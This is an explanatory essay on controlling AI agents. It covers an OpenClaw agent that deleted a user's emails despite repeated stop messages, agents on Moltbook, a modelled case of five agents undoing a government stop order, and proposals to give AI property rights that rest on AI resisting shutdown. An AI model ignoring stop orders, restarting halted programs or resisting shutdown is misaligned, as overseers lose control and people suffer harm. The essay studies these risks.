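Summer Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. For several weeks she tested an OpenClaw agent on an unimportant inbox. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, and it obeyed. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, and it began deleting emails without her approval.

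Willison reproduces Yue's explanation that the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step its developers call compaction. In Yue's case, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Yue was away from the computer and messaged the agent from her phone. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting. She ran to the machine, a Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and later told the agent it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

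Reports differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports a loss of more than 200 emails. Çıtak also writes that the agent recognised its mistake and stopped by itself, which seems to conflict with Yue's own message.

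Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw aborts a task only if the whole message matches an entry on a fixed list of stop phrases. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* suggests that the list then consisted mostly of single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". If so, the word "stop" alone might have stopped the run, while her longer, more emphatic orders matched nothing. The next version, 2026.2.24, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, though its release notes don't mention her (OpenClaw, 2026).

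OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, under the present defaults, any message other than a stop command only steers the task in progress, so the outcome depends on how the model responds. It advises users to ask the agent to end any programs it has left running in the background, but an operator who no longer trusts the agent needs a more reliable method. The formal stop command also failed during long compactions started by the user until developers fixed the fault in June 2026 (Openclaw Newsletter, 2026).

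Yue noticed the problem within minutes, knew which machine was responsible and had every right to stop it. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to stay on. But she had no switch that worked from where she was and did not depend on the agent's own software. Cancelling the agent's access to her mailbox through her email provider would probably have worked. If she had been on a long flight, she could have done nothing, and many of OpenClaw's users know much less about AI than she does.

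### Thousands of agents on one site

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is weaker evidence than it first seemed of what happens when agents with thousands of different owners meet. Within days, its agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and discussed a private language. But Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site could not tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. The security company also found the site's database open to anyone. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone who found the flaw could post as somebody else's agent, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had done so.

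In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li treated as a sign of human prompting. The rest fell in between. None of six famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

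Timing is indirect evidence, because a crash or a lost connection also makes an agent's timing irregular, and a person can prompt an agent on a schedule. Li could partly check the method because Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the leak and cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect each agent by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, as one would expect if people were watching over them. Three quarters of the agents Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown did not reappear during the study.

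The shutdown interrupted what the agents were doing together without anyone having to find their 17,000 owners, because all of it passed through one site. The agents themselves could keep running on their owners' machines. Narrower measures also worked. Four accounts had been writing about 32% of all comments, and their share dropped to 0.5% after the site intervened. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook changed their behaviour overnight in response to hard limits but largely ignored softer guidance.

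Moltbook was an easy case because hardly anyone needed it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments made by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Their activity followed some of the same statistical patterns as people's on similar sites, with a few posts attracting most of the attention, but their conversations rarely went deeper than a few replies. Their owners could leave without losing anything. Leaving would be harder for owners who depend on what their agents do together.

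### When no firm can afford to stop alone

Suppose ten freight firms use agents to book slots at the same port. Each agent reserves more slots than it needs, because its rivals' agents do so too, and the port clogs up. No agent is malfunctioning or disobeying anyone. The figures in this example are invented, in millions of dollars a month:

- A firm that uses agents earns 10 before delays.
- A firm that books by hand earns 7 if all ten do so. It earns only 3 before delays if any rival still uses agents, because customers leave for the faster service.
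- Each firm that uses agents causes delays that cost every firm, itself included, 0.5.

| Firms using agents | Each firm using agents earns | Each firm that has stopped earns |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | |
| Nine | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| One | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| None | | 7 |

If all ten firms stopped together, each would earn 7 instead of 5. But a firm that stops alone earns −1.5, and a firm that breaks a joint stop earns 9.5. Nine firms can't gain by stopping without the tenth, because each would earn 2.5, half of what it earned in the congested port. If the tenth firm is abroad, the other firms' government may have no way to make it join.

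A fine of 3 for using agents works only if the firms all stop at the same time. Once they have all stopped, a firm that starts using agents again earns 6.5 after the fine, less than the 7 it would earn by complying, so the stop lasts. But if all ten firms are still using agents when the fine takes effect, each earns 2 after paying it and would earn −1.5 by stopping alone, so none stops first. The fine would have to exceed 6.5 to make a firm stop whatever its rivals do. A regulator could therefore use a much smaller fine if it set a common date for stopping and could check that every firm had complied.

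Waiting makes the problem worse, because firms that rely on agents will let go of the clerks who used to book by hand. A joint stop might then be worth 4 to each firm instead of 7. All ten would then prefer the congestion to a joint stop, so none would switch off its agents, even though each firm still owns them and could do so.

Charging for unused reservations may be a better remedy than stopping the agents. The agents would have less reason to overbook, and the firms could keep most of the speed. The example also makes the problem easier to solve by assuming that the firms suffer from their own congestion. If it mainly harmed people living near the port, the firms would have no reason to agree to anything, and only a government or a court could make them.

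### Theories of many agents

Andrew Critch and David Krueger treated this kind of problem as part of AI safety in their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They classify situations by how many people or organisations are delegating work and how many AI systems are doing it. Most of the cases above fit their scheme.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
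| One person or organisation | The robot in the off-switch game | The agents that coordinated inside OpenAI |
| Many people or organisations | A model under an international project | OpenClaw agents, or the freight firms |

In each case people have to understand the systems, instruct them and keep control of them. Critch and Krueger expected companies to pay for research on making one system obey one customer, because that sells products. They worried that nobody would have the same incentive to work on many systems serving many people. They also worried that progress on obedience could bring a world with many such systems closer before anyone was ready for it.

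Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes how such a world might fail. Companies first automate their managers, because automated management is faster and cheaper. They increasingly make machines and materials to sell to one another, until people can no longer tell whether the arrangement benefits them. A company that slows down to find out loses business to the rest. Eventually industry uses up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and clean water. Critch argues that the process does not depend on any particular company or machine, because if one drops out, another takes over its part.

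Critch's scenario assumes that people fail to coordinate for a long time, even with very capable AI to advise them. Governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies had been competing to sell them, but the existence of substitutes made that agreement easier. In the freight example, a good substitute would raise the value of a joint stop, while growing dependence lowers it. The scenario is therefore most plausible where dependence grows faster than alternatives do.

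*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some leverage even where their votes count for little. If AI can do the work, that leverage shrinks. The losses can also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law. All of this could happen without AI systems rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

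Sienicki and Sienicki call the result permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of recovering it. This could happen even if people are still alive and prosperous. Delegating a great deal to AI does not meet that test so long as people can still take decisions back or replace the systems. There could therefore be a long period in which doing so remains possible in principle but gets harder every year.

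*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also from 2025, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, offers a more practical classification. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate. Agents with different aims may come into conflict, as the freight firms' agents do over slots. Or agents may collude, cooperating when people want them to compete, as pricing agents would if they kept prices high without being told to. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. Better communication, for example, helps agents coordinate but also makes it easier for them to collude.

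*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that the first AI with general, human-level ability might be a network of narrower agents rather than a single model. The agents would delegate tasks to one another according to what each does best. No developer would have trained or tested the network as a whole, and switching off one agent would only send its work to another. The paper proposes that such agents deal with one another in controlled markets, with records that auditors can inspect, reputations that agents can lose and people overseeing the market. Evidence from Moltbook gives the proposal some support, since limits built into the site worked when guidance did not.

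### Five agents that undo a stop order

These theories are broad, and evidence for them is thin. In the November paper *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) work out one small case exactly. In it, a government has lawfully stopped a high-risk AI program in a data centre. Five other agents help to operate the centre, handling planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. Each has a narrow job that looks harmless when reviewed on its own.

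The program can start again in two ways:

1. The scheduling agent classes the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it, so the continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services up, starts the new one.
2. The planning agent classes the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as missing from an emergency list. The flag cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original.

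From the starting position, no agent can defeat the order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can, counting each of the five agents by itself as a group. All 10 include the continuity agent and either the scheduler or both the planner and the cyber-defence agent. Emergency powers have the same flaw. Four offices each approve one power, and no single power can cause a failure, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations can.

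The danger comes from checking agents one at a time and assuming that a group of safe agents is safe. Distributing the permissions does not create the danger, because one agent holding all of them could do the same things. If earlier events have caused the program to be classed as critical and left an old flag or standby copy in the system, the continuity agent can restart the program without help from the other agents.

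Sahoo and Shenk also test remedies. Independent monitoring lets officials see that the program is running again, and a separate login lets them repeat the order, but the continuity agent can restart the program each time. The program stays stopped only if officials remove the power to restart it by the time they stop it, or record the order where the agents cannot change it. Even a protected record fails if the agents consult an out-of-date copy or if a successor program appears under a new name. The stricter versions also block some legitimate restarts.

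The authorities in this example have lost effective control, though they keep all their legal powers and may even own the hardware. Sahoo and Shenk use the term "compute-sovereignty capture" for cases where officials have no independent way left to regain control, and their model shows only a step towards that. They derived the results by hand, with an invented data centre and agents that follow fixed rules, so the counts don't measure how often real systems have this flaw. The restart problem is familiar, though. Much data-centre software automatically restores whatever its settings specify should be running, and OpenClaw now resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart.

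### Who answers for an agent, and how anyone can tell

When there are many agents with many owners, knowing who owns an agent and whether it can be stopped is not enough to resolve many problems. The freight firms can know both and still be stuck. It is more useful to ask who is responsible for what an agent does, how others can identify it, what rules govern its dealings with other agents, and whether people keep enough influence to change those rules.

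Within weeks, Moltbook shifted responsibility for agents' behavior from the agents to their users. Its early terms, which survive in an unofficial copy, held agents responsible for what they posted and asked owners to monitor them (Moltbook). An agent has no money and cannot appear in court, so in practice nobody was responsible for the posts. Meta bought the site in March and hired its founders (Fortune, 2026). Days later, new terms made users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The new terms also state that agents have no legal rights (Digital Today).

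This is clearer, and convenient for Meta. The MIT licence similarly disclaims liability on behalf of OpenClaw's authors. Responsibility therefore falls on the user, who chose to run the agent but may understand it least. Weeks of good behaviour in a test inbox misled even Yue, who is a specialist. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for the tasks and permissions they give an agent, and developers responsible for faults such as an instruction being lost in a summary.

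Holding someone responsible for what an agent does requires knowing whose agent it is. Moltbook's early terms let each X account claim one agent, but this did not stop people from registering dozens more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how weak checks and exposed credentials made identities ambiguous and impersonation easy on a large scale. A better system would tie each agent to a person or company that had proved its identity, and would let a platform or a bank cancel an agent's credentials once it caused trouble. OpenClaw's foundation has convened a council on agent identity, and Microsoft is selling agents that have their own identities. A register of everyone's agents would reduce privacy, however, because it would also record a good deal about their owners.

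Rules for dealings between agents can build on existing ones. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices move too fast, without needing to identify which trading programs are to blame. A port or an online marketplace could pause bookings in the same way. This would stop the interaction but leave each agent with its owner, much as Moltbook's 44 hours offline did. A pause works only where the agents have to go through a shared system, and somebody has to decide beforehand who may start it and who may end it.

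Influence is the hardest of these to measure, but two practical signs help. If an organisation can no longer do without its agents for a week, and the people who approve the agents' decisions never reject one, the organisation still has the right to decide but is no longer using it.

### Can ordinary law cope?

Lawyers answer much of this by pointing out that every agent still has an operator, and that the law has long held people responsible for what they do through others. AMLEGALS, a law firm, tells businesses that they are the principal if their agent leaks a secret or smears a competitor, and that "the bot did it" is no defence. It adds that records of agents coordinating prices could become evidence in a competition case. ComplexDiscovery notes that many legal systems can treat a company's agent as its representative or its tool.

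This is right for most incidents so far. A court can deal with an agent that defames someone or empties a customer's inbox without a theory of multi-agent risk, provided the victim can find the operator. Finding the operator may be the difficult part on a site with 88 agents per owner and stolen credentials in circulation. Better identification would fix that without changing the law of responsibility.

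The freight firms are a harder test because everyone knows who they are. Suppose a court made each firm pay in full for the delays it caused the other nine, which come to 4.5. A firm that stopped using agents while its rivals carried on would save the 4.5 but lose 6.5, so it would pay and keep using them. Suing the firms one by one would therefore leave the port as congested as before. The payment is less than the 6.5 because courts compensate people for damage, and losing customers to a faster rival does not usually count as damage.

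Legislators limit fishing catches and industrial pollution because individual lawsuits did not protect the fish or the air, and they could limit agents' bookings too. The lawyers' objection therefore holds only if "ordinary law" includes new rules for particular markets, because finding each agent's operator is not enough. Somebody has to write and enforce those rules and, for agents that trade across borders, agree them with other countries. Some legal scholars would go further and let AI systems own property, so that an agent could pay for the harm it does.

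## The proposal to let AI systems hold property and make contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the Virginia Law Review published in June 2026, develops this idea furthest. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein wrote it mainly to prevent a war between humans and AI systems, and secondarily to make AI systems pay for harm. (Goldstein also helped devise the systems that seek their own shutdown.) They argue that when a company owns a capable AI system outright, both sides have a reason to strike first, and that letting the system own property would remove much of that reason. Their argument requires only that AI systems respond to incentives, not that they are conscious or deserve rights.

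The article concerns systems that plan ahead, have some goals that people don't share, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control but cannot be sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein consider today's models too weak to count, because people can switch them off whatever goals the models have.

### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, a developer may retrain or delete its model at any time. Salib and Goldstein expect developers to do this to any system with partly wrong goals, because a model whose goals overlap 80% with the company's is worth more than one whose goals overlap 40%. A system that can foresee this expects to lose everything it is trying to achieve. If it resists, the police and the government will side with its owner, so it has a reason to disable them too.

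The article models this as a game between humans and AI systems. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by humans. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
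| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

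Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. The order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources the loser would have used and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation. For example, if the payoff for a one-sided attack were only 2,500, neither side would gain by breaking the peace, though fear of an attack could still start a war.

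Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst. A legal right not to be deleted would help a little. In the article's example, humans respect that right but make the AI work almost entirely for them, so the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would give it 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this works only if the total to divide exceeds 4,000, since the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no division would satisfy both, and the original dilemma would remain. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything the right gives it comes at humans' expense.

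### How repeated trade changes the game

Buyers and sellers face a small version of the same dilemma. In the article's example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side and no sale is worth 1. Someone who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so without courts neither side would trust the other. With an enforceable contract, the cheat has to pay damages and each side ends up with 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

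An AI and its developer can't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser would no longer be there to sue, and there might be no court left either. But they can make ordinary contracts, such as one in which the AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and the two sides can then make another. If each side gains 3 from every deal, then after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. At one deal a day, that takes about four and a half years.

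This calculation is fragile because it gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack erased its earlier gains from trade. A real attacker would keep those gains, so only the prospect of future trade can restrain it. Suppose each deal has a probability *q* of being the last. Future trade is then worth 3/*q* on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, the risk of a breakdown would have to stay below about 20% a year. Larger deals would allow a higher risk. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more rounds, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of rounds would be enough.

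Peace is also not the only stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If lasting trade is worth *V* to each side, the payoffs imply that the AI should keep the peace only if it thinks humans will do so with a probability above

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 10,000, a 17% probability of peace is enough. If *V* is 6,000, the AI must think peace more likely than war, and if *V* is barely above 5,000, it must be almost certain of peace. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before any system is strong enough to attack. Letting a weak system keep a share of what it produces would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up something they could have taken.

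### Which rights the proposal includes

Companies already have the three rights that the article would grant. It rejects several others that people regard as basic for themselves.

| Right | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making contracts | Grant | Makes repeated trade enforceable |
| Owning property | Grant | Otherwise anyone could take what the system had earned |
| Suing over harm | Grant | Otherwise people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it |
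| Improving itself | Refuse | A sudden gain in power would make people's promises to it less credible |
| Reproducing | Refuse | Copies could soon outnumber people and act together |
| Broad privacy | Refuse | It could hide new abilities, and uncertainty about strength makes war more likely |
| Voting and other political rights | Undecided | Foreign companies and immigrants trade securely without all of them |

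### What happens to the off switch

The proposal would make switching off an AI system much less routine. A developer now needs no reason to delete a model. If the model could sue over its deliberate destruction, a developer that deleted it just to free chips would presumably owe damages. A company that rented computing power to the system could presumably still cut it off for not paying, like any other customer.

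Regulators would have new powers over the AI system itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AI systems to report how they use computing power, to give regulators copies of their weights, and not to increase their own abilities without human oversight. A system that broke these rules could lose money or be barred from certain kinds of deal. These penalties could deter it only because it would now have property and the ability to make contracts. They would have to be heavy even when nobody had yet been harmed, because their purpose would be to keep the system from becoming ungovernable.

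If AI systems tried to seize power and failed, the article expects people to override their rights. It argues that this is less troubling than suspending a human's rights, because AI systems would have been granted rights for the sake of safety. But it does not specify who would decide that this had happened, or on what evidence. The article also proposes keeping some means of stopping AI systems by force. Even an unreliable off switch would make an attack riskier, as would a way to cripple production of advanced AI chips, which AI systems need more than people do.

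An off switch that can eliminate every copy of the AI without warning also lets humans strike first, which is the threat the AI faces in the game. The ability to sabotage chip factories is useful mainly for retaliation, so it deters an attack without posing as much of a first-strike threat.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejects the whole approach. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes his warning that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". The essay replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's. A legislature could, for instance, let officials stop a system immediately and hold a hearing afterwards, as long as they preserved its weights, and require stronger grounds for deletion. Bengio's worry would still apply to any procedure that made officials hesitate. OpenAI was slow to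 stop its agents in July 2026 even though no court was involved.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI's Off Switch paper) supports the proposal for a related reason. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear well before any could take over the world. People could alter or delete such an agent at any moment, so it would have a reason to hide its goals, escape, or ask for its freedom. He argues that if people always responded with tighter control, agents would learn to deceive better and people would have to watch them more closely. An agent with legal freedoms could pursue its goals openly.

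Barnett's example is an agent of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. Theft might get it imprisoned or switched off, which would mean fewer paperclips. If it can own money, it can work and buy them with its wages. Barnett also thinks the policy would do little harm if AI systems shared human goals, because they could give their earnings away. He would combine these freedoms with some technical controls.

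A critic compared the proposal to preventing burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, an agent that would gain by doing it will look for a way to do it undetected. The critic imagined an agent that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average, the agent would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would go ahead. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

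Barnett replied that people also have conflicting goals, and mostly live in peace because they usually gain less from crime and war than from bargaining. He added that few goals require harming others for its own sake. The critic answered that most people also have a strong desire to fit in, which an AI may lack. Barnett's case is convincing for agents that would probably be caught, so it supports better detection as much as it supports rights. It becomes less convincing as agents become more capable than the people watching them.

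### Would AI systems need human trade?

The proposal fails if people have nothing to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them, because its own effort is worth more on other work.

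An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time, but it might run short of chips. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could save its chips for its main goal and pay people to look after the machines. If it runs short of energy, however, it competes with people, who need energy too. The article accepts that such an AI would do better to take the energy and let people starve. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than having no dealings at all, but whether it is also better than taking resources by force depends on what the AI would lose by using force.

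### Can either side win, and can courts hold them to a bargain?

To show why war is wasteful, the article supposes that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

If the AI grows stronger and its chance of winning rises to 90%, then by the same calculation it can expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A bargain could still keep the peace, but it would leave humans with at most 28%, so they could lose most of what they have without a war. Barnett's critic similarly argued that the "negotiated solution" could amount to extortion on steadily worse terms.

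Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could win quickly and with few losses. They also acknowledge that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become that strong. They reply that without rights there would have been a war anyway, but this holds only if their original game is the right model. If people could have kept such a system under control, the rights would have given it time and money without preventing a war.

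Courts face the same limit. They could have trouble much earlier if a system kept its money or a copy of itself in another country, or if nobody could tell which system had signed a contract.

### One party or many?

The game treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by suggesting that the first AI of this kind may have no rivals, and that millions of copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, mostly copies of one model, are mixed evidence, since many helped the others to their own disadvantage but a few refused to take part.

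Whether copies of an AI share goals and money affects how the law can be enforced against them. If they do, a fine on one copy deters them all, but they can also attack together. If they don't, a copy might sign a contract, pass the proceeds to another and let itself be deleted, leaving the customer with nobody to sue. Courts or legislators would have to decide whether all the copies owed the debt.

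Humans don't act as a single player either. The article itself points out that a company keeps the benefits of shutting down a system while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. One developer that secretly deleted the AI systems it traded with could therefore ruin the trust that others had built.

### Property rights without people

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why AI systems might respect one another's property but ignore ours, a possibility Lermen also raised. Nobody expects a farmer who takes eggs from his hens to steal from his neighbours. Unlike people, AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's workings to check for honesty, or jointly build a successor that they all trust. The supplement compares human ownership of a world full of superhuman AI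 to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, who would not stay in charge for long, however they lost control.

Unlike hens on a farm, people facing defeat could destroy chips, power stations and data centres. Salib and Goldstein's account of power suggests that as long as people can do this, and their work is still worth buying, AI systems have a selfish reason to include them in the bargain. Barnett's argument supports the same conclusion, since excluding people would mean a damaging fight that a deal could avoid.

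This answer works only while people can still do serious damage, and If Anyone Builds It describes a time when they can't. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would be useless against an AI that strong. The disagreement is about how long AI will stay moderately powerful. Salib and Goldstein expect this period to last through the short and medium term, and think trade could stay worthwhile long after AI surpasses people. If one system pulled far ahead within months, there would be little time to build up trade.

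### Are AI systems like companies?

Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already lets companies hold property and make contracts, and companies also have goals of their own. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds the comparison misleading. A company is a group of people, and a court can trace its decisions to them. Even the people who built an AI system may not understand its decisions. Making the system a legal person could let those people avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

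Giving the car property would solve only part of this problem, because a manufacturer could still leave it with far too little money, much as people use shell companies to avoid debts. Chesterman prefers requiring developers to keep traceable records, oversee their systems and set money aside for possible harm. He thinks most states could make AI a legal person but that none should do so now. He would reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

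He describes four options for legislators: reserving legal personality for people and their institutions, banning self-aware or self-replicating machines, letting AI act for people but never in its own name, and coordinating any change through an international charter. The third option, letting AI act only for people, would suit most business uses, and electronic agents already make contracts this way. It would not change Salib and Goldstein's game, because the AI would still keep none of what it earned.

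Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. An Agence France-Presse report in Japanese (2026) adds that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to be clearly responsible for what those agents do.

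The law could let an AI system own property without releasing its developer from liability. If a system with $1 million caused $10 million of harm, it could pay what it had and the developer could pay the other $9 million. That would address much of the Pope's concern and Chesterman's. But a developer that is liable for whatever a system does will want the power to retrain it or shut it down, and the proposal would take most of that power away.
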